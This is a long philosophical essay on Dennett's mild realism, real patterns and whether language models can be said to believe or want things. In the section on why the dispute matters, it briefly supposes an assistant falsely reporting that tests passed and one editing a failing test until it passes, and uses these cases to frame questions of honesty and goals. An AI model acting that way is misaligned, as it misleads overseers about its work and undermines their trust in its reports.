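# Real patterns and mild realism about the beliefs and goals of AI systems

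## What is in dispute when someone says that an AI believes or wants something?

Mild realism, the view of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), holds that beliefs, desires and similar states are real because they are patterns in what a person, an animal or a machine does. Dennett held that an observer can pick out these patterns only by treating the thing as a rational agent. He placed his view between the view that a belief is a structure inside the believer and the view that talk of belief is merely a useful way of speaking. The debate was originally about people, animals and chess programs, but it now also bears on language models, because engineers and safety researchers routinely describe them as believing, knowing and wanting things.

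A software project uses a tool called Yarn to fetch the code libraries it depends on. A coding assistant, an AI system that edits files and runs commands, keeps issuing commands for a rival tool called npm. "It thinks we're on npm," the programmer tells a colleague. The colleague understands at once and can guess that the assistant will put npm in the setup instructions, and that it will probably switch to Yarn once someone points to the right configuration file. It is much less clear what would make the remark true.

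"Thinks" in this remark refers to a propositional attitude, which is a state such as believing, wanting or intending that something be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P a sentence that expresses a proposition. A proposition is what sentences with the same meaning have in common, so "snow is white" and its German translation express the same one. In the programmer's remark, the subject is the assistant, the attitude is belief, and the proposition is that the project uses npm. The remark does not require the assistant to be considering the matter at that moment, since people are not consciously thinking about most of what they believe at any given time.

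The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts the attitudes into belief-like ones (believing, suspecting, expecting) and desire-like ones (desiring, wishing, hoping). The two kinds differ in their direction of fit with the world. If a project uses Yarn, an assistant that believes it uses npm is mistaken, while an assistant that wants it to use npm has made no mistake, even though it hasn't got what it wants.

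### Rival readings of the remark

A full realist thinks the programmer is reporting a definite inner state that represents the project as using npm and causes the npm commands. Jerry Fodor defended the best-known version of this view, which holds that beliefs are formulas in an inner "language of thought", somewhat like the instructions a computer stores in machine code. To count as a belief, a stored formula must also be available for drawing conclusions and working out how to get things done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept that central cases of belief involve an inner representation with the same content as the belief, though many reject Fodor's inner sentences. If engineers looked inside the assistant and found no such state, a full realist would have to call the programmer's remark false, even if it had predicted the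 commands well.

For a mild realist such as Dennett, the remark that an AI assistant believes something is true if the assistant's behaviour has a pattern that the belief captures. A pattern is, roughly, a regularity that allows a description shorter than a list of every data point. Whether some inner structure matches the pattern is a separate empirical question. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's essay "True Believers", quotes his point that someone can doubt that the brain contains a second, matching pattern without doubting the pattern in behaviour. Mild realism is a form of interpretationism, which *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines as the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that an interpreter can make sense of as rational in light of them. The other leading interpretationist is the philosopher Donald Davidson.

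An instrumentalist treats the remark as a tool and judges it by whether it works. On this view, if "it thinks we're on npm" helps the colleague anticipate the next command, nobody should want more from the remark. Instrumentalists commonly add that no definite underlying fact settles what anyone really believes, or that such remarks are never strictly true.

Fictionalists agree that the remark is useful, but they compare it to storytelling or metaphor. In *Fictionalism and the folk*, Toon gives the example of someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. The speaker does not think that Italy is footwear, but still conveys where Crotone lies on the coast. Toon is writing about people, but his account is easily extended to AI systems. The programmer pretends that the assistant contains a belief, and by pretending asserts something that may be true, namely that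 the assistant is in a condition that makes the pretence appropriate. Taken literally, the words mean what a full realist supposes they mean, but the programmer is not committed to them in that sense. A fictionalist of Toon's kind can remain agnostic about whether inner beliefs exist.

Eliminativists hold that there are no beliefs at all, in assistants or in programmers. Paul Churchland, the best-known of them, regards everyday talk of belief and desire as a primitive theory of behaviour that neuroscience will replace, much as chemistry replaced the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. An eliminativist may still make remarks like the programmer's in casual conversation, just as people still speak of the sun going down.

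Philosophers disagree about whether Dennett is a realist or an instrumentalist about beliefs. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) ordered five positions from most to least realist: Fodor's "industrial-strength Realism", Davidson's "regular strength realism", his own mild realism, Richard Rorty's view that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders, and Churchland's eliminativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the same paper under "soft" instrumentalism, on which beliefs are real in the way the equator is: no line is marked on the ground, but it can still be true that a country lies on the equator. ("Hard" instrumentalism denies that beliefs exist in any sense, as eliminativism does, but adds that belief talk is useful.) Dennett contributed to the confusion by calling his own position "instrumentalism", a choice he later came to regard as "a tactical error", according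 to Stich's *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*. At the end of *Real Patterns*, he declined to call his view either realism or instrumentalism because he thought the view was clearer than either label.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Defenders of all five positions on Dennett's scale accept that ascribing beliefs and desires predicts human behaviour very reliably, but they disagree about why it does. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) examined how such predictions work through the example of a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. He described three strategies the person could use, which he called stances.

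Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a machine will do from the state of its hardware and the laws of nature. In principle, a person playing a game against a computer could trace the electrical effects of their last move through every component until the machine printed its reply, but nobody does this because there are too many variables. People use the physical stance when something has broken, and they have no substitute for it then. For example, they rely on physics to predict that a machine will not respond because its power cable is unplugged or there is flood water in it.

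The design stance requires knowledge of what the machine is built to do. A player who has the program can predict the machine's move by following the instructions step by step and assuming that every part does its job. The prediction doesn't depend on what the parts are made of. The player can divide the machine into units that generate strategies and test their consequences, into smaller parts such as multipliers and dividers, or into still smaller ones such as transistors and switches. Whichever level the player chooses, a malfunction will make the prediction wrong.

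A player who takes the intentional stance ignores the computer's circuits and code and asks what its best move would be. To answer, the player has to assign the computer weighted goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the constraints of the rules, and information about the board. The information may include facts about the opponent, such as an inability to see four moves ahead or a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. The player then works out the most reasonable move for something with those goals and that information, and expects the computer to make it. Dennett thought it a small step to call the information the computer's beliefs and the goals its desires.

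The method is risky, and Dennett listed the ways it can go wrong. The player may have misjudged the computer's goals or information, there may be no single best move, or the computer may be better than the player at finding it. The program may also have a flaw that no rational opponent would have. Dennett later estimated that the method usually rules out about ninety per cent of the legal moves in chess, so a player facing thirty legal moves would still have to consider three. Where the stances conflict, a correct physical prediction overrides a design prediction, and a design prediction overrides an intentional one, but the more dependable methods require far more computation and are harder to transfer from one system to another. As early as 1971 he judged that the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, which left an opponent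 only the intentional stance. The same person can move between stances without contradiction, taking one as the machine's opponent, another when redesigning it and a third when repairing it.

None of this commits anyone to a view about whether the computer really has beliefs. Dennett set that question aside in 1971. He defined an intentional system as something whose behaviour one can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and he remarked that a player who prefers to speak of "belief-analogues" will calculate the same moves. But he warned against trying to avoid the question by saying that the computer has only "information". A man who owns an encyclopedia in a language he cannot read possesses the information in it, in a sense, but a machine that uses its information to choose a move possesses it in a stronger sense, which is already very close to belief. In "True Believers",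 as *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes it, Dennett took a position on the question he had earlier left open. He called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though he held that people can discern it only by adopting the predictive strategy and can confirm it only by that strategy's success.

### What a language model is

The coding assistant differs from the chess computer in a way that matters for the design stance. Programmers wrote the chess program's rules for choosing a move, but no one spelled out a language model's way of responding. It comes from a training procedure that developers wrote.

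A language model is a large network of simple mathematical operations that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. Developers train the network on an enormous body of text. At each step, the training program compares the network's prediction with the word that actually came next and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make that word more probable. The text given to the finished model is called the prompt. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) gives the example of the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", to which the model adds "Neil Armstrong", and the prompt "Twinkle twinkle", to which it adds "little star". The model performs the same operation in both cases, although only the first result is a statement about the real world.

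A model with only this training continues text and doesn't especially tend to answer questions. Shanahan explains how a hidden prefix to the prompt can turn it into a conversational partner. The prefix introduces a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent and gives a couple of sample exchanges, followed by the user's real question. The most likely continuation is then the sort of thing such an agent would write. Developers of current assistants also build in the character by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, for instance on chosen examples of good answers or with rewards for answers that human raters prefer. The character the model writes as is called its persona. The default is usually a helpful assistant, but the same model can write as a pirate or a crooked accountant if prompted to.

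So the "it" in "it thinks we're on npm" could refer to the trained network, the assistant persona, or the whole product with its file access and stored notes. Shanahan urges people to distinguish the bare network from the system around it, because people use "language model" for both. In the language agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, a program records observations and plans as ordinary sentences in a file and feeds the relevant ones back to the model when the agent has to act. A coding assistant's file might contain a line stating that the project uses npm, and one could then ask whether the belief is that line, something in the network that processes it, or neither.

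Researchers can also look inside the network. As it processes a prompt, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations, which change with every prompt while the weights stay fixed. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect some property from these activations. To build one here, researchers would run the model on many descriptions of projects, some using npm and some using Yarn, record the activations, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. They would then test it on new projects. Success would show that the activations carry the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract. A full realist also needs evidence that the network uses this information when it produces a command, because a belief in the full realist's sense causes behaviour.

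### Where the choice of reading matters

The dispute matters little to the programmer with the wrong commands, because the fix is the same on every reading. Shanahan similarly observes that it is harmless for people to say their phone thinks they are in the car park, because nobody takes the phrase seriously enough to reason with the phone. People do take such phrases seriously when they talk about language models, and three questions about these systems depend on what the phrases mean.

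An honesty norm forbids a speaker to assert what it believes to be false. An assistant that says the tests passed when they failed has therefore broken the norm only if it believed they had failed.

Researchers use the term latent knowledge for information that a model has and can use but does not report, and they hope to recover it with probes and similar methods. Whether there is always a definite fact to recover depends on what it takes for a model to believe one thing while writing another.

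The dispute is about whether there is a fact about what a model is aiming at. An assistant that edits a failing test until it passes may want working code and be pursuing it badly, or it may want only the passing result. Both descriptions fit much of the same behaviour, and the rival positions disagree about whether anything further has to make one of them correct.

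## What makes a pattern real, and why would beliefs count?

Mild realism depends on a difference between a pattern that is really in someone's behaviour and one that an observer only imagines. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett looked for that difference in much simpler cases, such as grids of dots. He reasoned that if a middle position can be shown to be right about the dots, it could at least be right about beliefs.

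Dennett had earlier compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody could find by taking an object apart, but physicists use them all the time. Among his critics, Peter Smith thought centres of gravity were plainly useful fictions, while Fred Dretske thought they were plainly real. Dennett wanted to know what makes some abstract objects worth taking seriously, and did not want to argue about whether abstract objects exist. As an example, he defined his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. It exists in whatever sense a centre of gravity does, but it is hard to imagine a scientist having any use for it. He used the idea of a pattern to explain why some abstract objects deserve to be taken seriously.

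### Six frames of dots

Dennett wrote a program that prints ten rows of ninety dots, ten black, then ten white, and so on, to make five black bars on a white background, a pattern he called bar code. He then had the program reverse some dots at random and printed six frames with different amounts of this noise: 1 per cent in D, 10 per cent in B, 25 per cent in A and C, 33 per cent in E and 50 per cent in F. The bars in D are almost perfect. In F, each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, so nobody could tell the frame from pure noise, although the same program produced it.

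Someone who knows how F was made may want to say that bar code is in there but indiscernible. Dennett thought "indiscernible pattern" was close to a contradiction, because a pattern is by definition something a pattern-recogniser could pick up. But he also didn't want patterns to depend on what people happen to notice, so he borrowed a measure of what is discernible in principle from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

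Suppose a sender has to transmit a frame of 900 black or white dots to someone who can't see it. The sender can always send a bit map, which reports the color of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits. Chaitin called a series random if the smallest program that produces it has about as many bits as the series itself. If a shorter exact description exists, the series has a pattern. Dennett accordingly held that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

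The sender can't avoid this by naming the frames and transmitting just the letter F. A method of description has to work for any frame, and giving every possible 900-dot frame its own name would require names up to 900 bits long.

For frame D, Dennett suggested stating the bar-code rule and then listing the dots that break it. He did not count the bits this takes. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 9.8 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 900), so listing frame D's roughly nine wrong dots takes about 88 bits. Frame B has about ninety wrong dots, which take 883 bits to list. The rule itself needs perhaps fifty more, so the total is already longer than the 900-bit bit map. For frame A, with about 225 wrong dots, the list takes about 2,200 bits, more than twice the bit map, so by this method frame A has no pattern, even though anyone can see the bars.

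A cleverer sender can use fewer bits by going through frame A two dots at a time and reporting only whether each dot obeys the rule, which both sides already know. Each dot obeys it three times out of four, so both dots in a pair obey it nine times out of sixteen. The sender gives this most common case the shortest signal, 0. If only the second dot is wrong, the signal is 10; if only the first is wrong, it is 110; and if both are wrong, it is 111. A pair then takes 27/16 bits on average, and the 450 pairs take about 759 bits. The best possible code of this kind uses −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits per dot, where p is the proportion of wrong dots, or about 730 bits for the whole of frame A.

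| Frame | Noise | Wrong dots (expected) | Bits to list them | Bits in the best code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 88 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 883 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 2,208 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 2,915 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,416 | 900 |

Even with fifty bits added for the rule, the best code is shorter than the bit map for every frame except F. So frame A has a real pattern that the obvious description doesn't capture. Dennett counts a pattern as real even if nobody has found the shorter description. Without that proviso, the bar code pattern would have become real in frame A only when somebody thought of a better code.

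Dennett remarks in a footnote that a computer's random number generator is a short routine, and that anyone who has the routine can reproduce its output exactly. If the routine, its starting value and the printing program together fit into fewer than 900 bits, then frame F has a real pattern after all by his criterion. If F were truly random noise, it would almost certainly have none.

Pattern also comes in degrees, which a yes-or-no criterion hides. Geometry Matters reproduces a demonstration by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, who compressed six 65-kilobyte checkerboard images with increasing amounts of noise. The compressed sizes were 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes. This compression method found no pattern it could use in the last image, but the image may still contain one.

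### Seeing a pattern and betting on it

Whether people notice a pattern depends on how the data is presented and what they already know. If a sender converted frame B into hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots, a human reader would probably take the result for random digits, because groups of four don't line up with bars ten dots wide. Expert chess players can memorise a position from a real game at a glance, but they do much worse when the same pieces are arranged at random, while novices find both boards equally hard. Dennett concluded that creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns that were there all along but are invisible to humans.

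People may also want different things from a description, such as every wrong dot, only the proportion of wrong dots, or only the bars. For anyone who wants only the proportion, frames A and C show the same pattern, bar code with 25 per cent noise, even though different dots are wrong in each.

Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot in a series. Jones bets on plain bar code and expects to lose about a third of the time, as he would in frame E. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and his more complicated rule fails only 5 per cent of the time. When Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance, Jones answers that he is getting at least as rich, because his rule is so easy to apply that he can place many more bets. Dennett thought that both patterns were real, and that the choice between them depends on how much harm errors do and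 how much effort calculation takes. Engineers make the same choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's. This trade-off also appears in the evolution of many animals. In an example Dennett took from the philosopher William Wimsatt, an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater averages over the area where the ants are.

### A chess player made of dots

The frames are static, but beliefs are supposed to help us predict what something will do next, so Dennett turned to mathematician John Horton Conway's Game of Life. It runs on a grid of square cells, each with eight neighbours and each either ON or OFF. At every time step, a cell with exactly two ON neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns ON or stays ON, and any other cell turns OFF or stays OFF.

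Three ON cells in a row show how the rule works. The middle cell has two ON neighbours and stays ON. The two end cells have one each and go OFF. The cells directly above and below the middle have three each and come ON, so the row becomes a column. On the next tick, it becomes a row again.

A glider is a shape of five cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal after four ticks. After eight ticks, it has no cell in common with the original. Ladyman writes in *Patterns All The Way Up* that gliders "persist only structurally". No cell ever moves, but an observer who thinks in terms of moving gliders can predict a great deal without working through the grid. Such an observer also learns that a shape called an eater can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. These predictions are usually right but can fail because stray debris can break either object, whereas someone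 who applies the basic rule to every cell never makes a mistake.

Mathematicians have proved that a universal computer, one that can run any program, could exist on this grid, with streams of gliders serving as its tape. William Poundstone, who wrote a book on the game, estimated that a self-reproducing version would need about ten trillion cells. At one millimetre per cell, a screen showing it would be about three kilometres across. The universal computer could run a chess program and play against itself.

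Anyone could predict the machine's next move perfectly by applying the rule, but they would have to work out the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand ticks, which is around a billion billion steps. Someone who recognised the machine as a chess player could instead work out White's best move. If that move is rook takes queen, they can also predict which stream of gliders will emerge next, because they know which gliders stand for which moves. The prediction may fail, since the program may play badly or debris may wreck the machine, but it takes far less work and anyone can check it against the cells.

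### From chess to belief

Dennett thought the saving was at least as great in ordinary life as in the Game of Life. Anyone can predict that a person will duck a thrown brick, because the person will see it and want to avoid it. Making the same prediction from physics would require tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the eye to the muscles. Dennett also thought the pattern of belief and desire passes the betting test, and he contrasted it with astrology, which has its own elaborate system of patterns. People have got rich by selling astrological patterns to others, but nobody has got rich by betting on them.

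Dennett's argument does not need a matching structure in the head, such as Fodor's inner sentences. He pointed to regularities that exist because they are good design. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics although no bird contains a statement of them, and he thought a brain could likewise develop rational habits without representing the rules of reasoning.

He also made a stronger claim in a footnote. Some readers of a draft had taken him to mean that beliefs don't cause anything. He replied that whoever finds such a predictive pattern has found a causal power, by which he meant a difference in the world that makes a later difference. Experimenters can test for it, he said, by changing one variable at a time. His example was a sign reading "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window. The sign produces the belief that lunch is free more reliably in New York than in Tokyo. Changes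 in what passers-by can understand the sign to mean predict changes in the crowd better than changes in the colour of the lettering do.

Predictive success alone would not justify this claim. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not start one. The sign is different because changing what people believe about lunch changes how many of them come in. Dennett's claim is convincing for patterns that pass this further test, where changing the pattern changes what it predicts. A gambler's winnings are not enough to show that a pattern passes it.

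Ladyman doubts that even gliders are "genuinely causal". He argues that the cells don't really interact, because the mechanism that makes the system work is hidden in the computation behind the grid. Gliders pass Dennett's test, since deleting one before it reaches an eater changes what happens next, but Ladyman also wants a mechanism. Living things have one, and Ladyman himself contrasts gliders with organisms, which have to exploit physical and chemical processes to survive. This only partly helps the case for beliefs, because the nerves and muscles involved in ducking may not divide up in a way that matches the beliefs.

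### What counts as the data?

Dennett could compare descriptions of a frame because everyone agreed in advance that the data were 900 dots. Human behaviour has no such agreed division into elements. The philosopher John Haugeland raised this difficulty in "Pattern and Being" (1993), pointing out that Dennett uses "pattern" in two senses. One is an orderly arrangement of elements that are already given, like the dots. The other is whatever a suitable observer can recognise. Compression measures patterns in the first sense, but Dennett's claims about belief seem to need the second.

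On Haugeland's view, as *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains it, people recognise rooks, queens and pawns because they know the standards that make something a chess piece. A rook can be a lump of wood or a stream of gliders, and it counts as a rook only because of its place in the game. So someone must recognise a game of chess before there is a list of moves to compress. In *Reading for Feburary* (Streetlight, 2016), a discussion of the essay on an online philosophy forum, a participant explains that this can still be objective because a thing can violate the standards, and observers can tell from a violation that they have misidentified it. If a supposed bishop moves along a row, they have mistaken the piece or the game. For beliefs, the corresponding standard is rationality.

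Haugeland treated the question as one of ontology, the study of what exists. Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, his reply to the critics in the same volume, was wary of doing ontology. He called himself "shy about drawing ultimate conclusions" on topics such as reality and truth, and said he was only working out some surprising implications of the standard scientific picture. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* criticizes Haugeland's own account, arguing that it comes close to making our relation to the world a matter of convention and so falls short of the objectivity he wanted.

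*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (Millhouse, 2022) raises a related problem. Millhouse accepts that data are compressible if and only if they have a pattern. But Dennett also treats a high-level model as a compressed version of what a system's small parts do. Millhouse argues that the practice of data scientists complicates this view and undermines the traditional justification for real patterns.

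Nobody could rebuild the chess machine's ten trillion cells from the message that the rook will take the queen, so the message is not a compressed copy of the grid. Dennett allowed for inexact copies, but once a description may leave things out, being shorter than the bit map does very little to show that the pattern is real. "About half the dots are black" is a very short and true description of frame A, but it is almost useless to a gambler. Someone who knows that the frame is bar code with 25 per cent noise will win three bets in four.

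The argument can be repaired by measuring the saving on a record of the moves instead of the cells. In a position with thirty legal moves, recording which one the machine chose takes about 4.9 bits. If the choice is nearly always among the three moves that the intentional stance leaves open on Dennett's estimate, recording it takes only a little more than 1.6 bits. Over a game of forty moves, that saves up to about 130 bits for each player. The description of the machine's goals also takes up bits, but it can be reused for every later game. Any predictor that beats chance can shorten a record in this way. However, the record has to be a record of moves, and Haugeland's point was that moves exist only for someone who already understands the game. By the same reasoning, the pattern of someone's beliefs is a pattern in actions that an observer has already described as actions. It can be perfectly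 objective, but it does not emerge from the physics without interpretation.

### Too many patterns

By Dennett's criterion, a great many patterns are real. For example, a description of frame D as bar code with one particular dot reversed is about ten bits longer than a description of it as plain bar code, but still hundreds of bits shorter than the bit map. It therefore counts as another real pattern, and there are hundreds of others like it. Andersen's *Pattern Ontologies At Work* collects stranger examples that critics use against pattern-based views, such as every third car to pass a junction, or the tip of someone's nose together with a distant mountain.

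*Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) quotes and criticises a stricter definition that James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). Ladyman and Ross require a pattern to be projectible, which means that it also holds in data beyond those in which it was found. Some model must also encode the pattern with less "logical depth" than the bit map has. Logical depth is roughly the amount of computing needed to unfold a compact description. Finally, the pattern must be indispensable, so it does not count if a physically possible device could make the same predictions by computing a simpler real pattern. Bar code with one dot reversed fails this last condition because plain bar code already predicts everything worth predicting.

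McAllister objects that the mention of a physically possible device makes the definition rely on current physics to decide what is real, which the definition was supposed to help settle. He also reads the last condition as allowing only one real pattern in any set of data, and gives examples of data with several, such as mean sea level. Measured against a frame fixed to the Earth's crust, sea level is around twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. It is also some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because of uneven gravity, and about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, a local difference of the kind oceanographers attribute to tides, currents and similar causes. McAllister's reading looks too strict, because nobody could predict the bulge around Iceland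 from the shape that rotation produces, so both of those patterns seem to pass the test.

McAllister also argues, more radically, that no criterion can work. Any data set is the sum of any chosen pattern and whatever remains after subtracting it, so an analyst can split the same data into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways. He argues that compression can't pick out the real patterns because how well a pattern compresses the data depends on the noise. Suppose a structure in the world causes one pattern, and a second pattern in the same data has no such cause. An experimenter could rearrange the other causes until the second pattern compressed the new data better than the first. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

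Frames D and F are nearly an example, since the same program produced both and bar code compresses only D. But McAllister assumes that a real pattern is evidence of a particular structure that caused it. Dennett asked only that the pattern help someone describe or predict the data, and he accepted that F's noise had obliterated the bars. McAllister also argues that any limit on how noisy a projectible pattern may be would be arbitrary. But when black and white dots are evenly balanced, the limit is not arbitrary, because at 50 per cent noise betting on the pattern works no better than tossing a coin.

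Andersen is more permissive, arguing that a definition of patterns doesn't have to exclude useless ones, just as the rules of chess don't have to stop people from losing on purpose. Someone could try to build a science on every third car, but they would soon find that the pattern connects with nothing else and supports no further inferences. Andersen also regards compressibility as a symptom of a pattern rather than its definition, because something like a fingerprint could be incompressible and still be recognisable if it turned up again. This makes the notion of a pattern even broader than Dennett's, and we find out which patterns are good by trying to use them. Ascriptions of belief do well by that standard, because we can combine what someone believes, wants and can see to predict what they will do.

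Ladyman and Ross's stricter test is still worth applying to particular ascriptions. Suppose the coding assistant issues npm commands only because a fixed template contains them. Then "it copies the template" predicts the commands just as well as the belief that the project uses npm, and is simpler, so we don't need to ascribe the belief. Now suppose the assistant also puts npm in the setup instructions, looks for npm's files when something breaks, and stops doing both once it has read the configuration file. The belief predicts all of this, which no rule about a template does. Ladyman asks for something similar of real objects in general. In science, such objects show up in several independent kinds of data, which gliders never can.

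## How does mild realism differ from full realism, instrumentalism and fictionalism?

Defenders of the five positions on Dennett's scale explain differently why talk about beliefs succeeds, and their explanations largely determine what each takes a belief to be.

Fodor explains the pattern in a person's behaviour by saying that it exists in a purer form inside the head. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compared this to the program that printed his dot frames, since anyone who looked inside the program would find the bars intact. Fodor would likewise expect an instrument that could read the brain's inner sentences to show a person's beliefs more clearly than their behaviour does. He attributes the noise to slips, distractions and the observer's mistakes.

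Davidson and Dennett think the pattern comes from how a person's whole brain and body are disposed to behave. Saying "She thinks the bank is closed" is like measuring those dispositions, and it can be accurate even if no single item in her head corresponds to that belief. Davidson counts as the stronger realist because he thinks two good interpretations of one person differ only as Fahrenheit and Celsius readings of the same temperature do, while Dennett thinks they can really conflict.

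Dennett presents Rorty as doubting that there is any success to explain when people interpret one another in terms of beliefs, since they also encourage one another to think that it works. Churchland, by contrast, calls everyday psychology "a marvelous intellectual achievement", but he expects neuroscience to replace it with something better.

Dennett replied to Churchland that a better pattern may take too much work to use. Neuroscience is bound to predict some behavior that we get wrong when we predict from beliefs, but the more detail it needs, the closer it comes to listing every data point. Dennett offered to discuss odds with anyone who wanted to bet on a replacement that was better overall. His reply shows at most that people would keep talking about beliefs, and Churchland could answer that people still talk about sunsets even though they know the sun doesn't circle the Earth. To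 show that beliefs would still be real, Dennett needs his earlier claim that one gambler's crude pattern, Jones's, remains real after the other gambler, Brown, has found a better one.

### Bars that nobody drew

Dennett's case against Fodor starts with a second set of dot frames, which he made by a different process. He began with black dots scattered around five evenly spaced centres, denser near each centre and without sharp edges. A simple routine then repeatedly placed a narrow window, three dots high, at random positions on the frame and changed all the dots inside it to the majority colour. Mostly black columns tended to become entirely black, and mostly white columns entirely white, so bars with fairly sharp edges appeared even though the routine contained no description of a bar.

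A careful observer can tell the two sets apart, because the first program almost always puts its edges at exactly every tenth dot, while the second often misses by one. Dennett thought it could still be rational to ignore the difference and describe both as bar code.

He found the same idea in the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's work on practical reasoning. Aristotle had set out such reasoning as a series of steps from something a person wants to an action that will bring it about. Anscombe thought it would generally be absurd to read these steps as a record of what people actually think. Someone who puts the kettle on for tea has usually not gone through them mentally. She valued Aristotle's account because it describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions".

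But beliefs often seem to have precise contents, as sentences do, and Fodor's inner sentences would explain this. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) suggested that the precision comes from having to talk. He imagined a customer who asks for some baked beans and hears the waiter reply, "How many?" The customer never wanted a particular number of beans, but answering would give them a more exact desire than they started with. Dennett thought people face milder versions of this demand all the time. A theorist who looks only at the resulting statements will easily conclude that beliefs are sentences stored in the head.

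None of this rules out inner sentences, and Dennett expected some loose version of Fodor's hypothesis to prove correct. The argument for inner sentences is that the brain is finite, yet it can learn new behaviour, words and theories almost without limit, and human language is the only known model of a system of representation that could make this possible. Dennett summed this up as "what else could it be?" and thought it a good reason to investigate inner sentences, but not to treat their existence as certain. His dispute with Fodor is therefore about whether people would still have beliefs if no inner sentences were found, and Dennett thought they would.

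### Astrologers, lecterns and Martians

Dennett answered Rorty by pointing out that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart shows where the rocks are. Talking about beliefs helps people deal with one another in a similar way. Mutual encouragement alone can't explain this, because astrology should then work as well among its followers, and its patterns don't help them win bets.

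In *True Believers*, Dennett also considered what would follow if astrology worked for some people. He called such people "astrological systems" and said that researchers would rightly want to know why the method worked on them. So far as anyone knows, no such people exist, but people can predict the behaviour of many things by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Observers have to find out which things these are.

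A critic may object that an interpreter can make the method work on anything by choosing beliefs and desires to fit behaviour that is already known. Dennett's own example was the lectern he was speaking from. If the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, it would be rational for it to stay put, and it does. Dennett rejected the ascription because everyone already knew what the lectern would do.

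The philosopher Mark Richard argued that Dennett still could not say what isn't a belief. Dennett (1994) answered in *Get Real*, a reply to his critics, that a single correct prediction counts for almost nothing. An interpreter who assumes that a person is rational can produce as many new predictions as anyone asks for, and most of them will do far better than chance, but nobody can do this with a lectern.

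An instrumentalist can accept all of this and still say that beliefs are only a convenience for creatures who can't do enough physics. Robert Nozick put this objection to Dennett by imagining Martians who can predict everything people do from the movements of particles, including the figures that Wall Street will print days later. These Martians don't need the intentional stance, so it seems that people would not be believers from their point of view.

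Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They can predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways, or somebody else could have placed it, and the market would have gone on the same way. Martians who did not see this would have failed to understand the event, much as someone who doesn't realise that several kinds of spark plug would fit an engine fails to understand the engine.

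He then imagined a contest between a Martian and a human. They watch Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She asks the caller whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating details such as the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away. To the Martian, it will seem like magic that the human got the answer from so little information.

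A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford objected that the Martian would not be surprised, because it could have used physics to predict what the human would say. Dennett agreed that it could, but he thought the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism cut off from nearly all the relevant events had produced a true sentence about the car. He also admitted that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who bets with a human already treats that human as having beliefs and must think of itself as having them too.

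Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, makes a similar point with a more ordinary example. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. Bennett finds it incredible that these episodes would all share some physiological feature that is absent from behaviour unrelated to food. They belong together because in each one the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get some.

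In *Get Real*, Dennett conceded that for any belief ascription, some enormously long list of physical conditions would give the same predictions. He thought this unimportant, since a list of the same kind would match "is a herbivore", and nobody concludes that there are no herbivores. The Martians are therefore a good answer to an instrumentalist who says that belief talk only makes up for human ignorance. They have a complete physics, and they could still discover what all the ways of placing an order for shares have in common. An instrumentalist could accept that this similarity exists and decline to call it a belief, but very little of the original disagreement would then remain.

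### A machine with every answer written down

Full realists have their own thought experiment, from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagined a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour on any subject. Its programmers have written one sensible reply in advance to each possible opening remark, then one to each possible response to that reply, and so on to the end of the hour. Because the machine only has to find its place in this tree of replies and print the next line, Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

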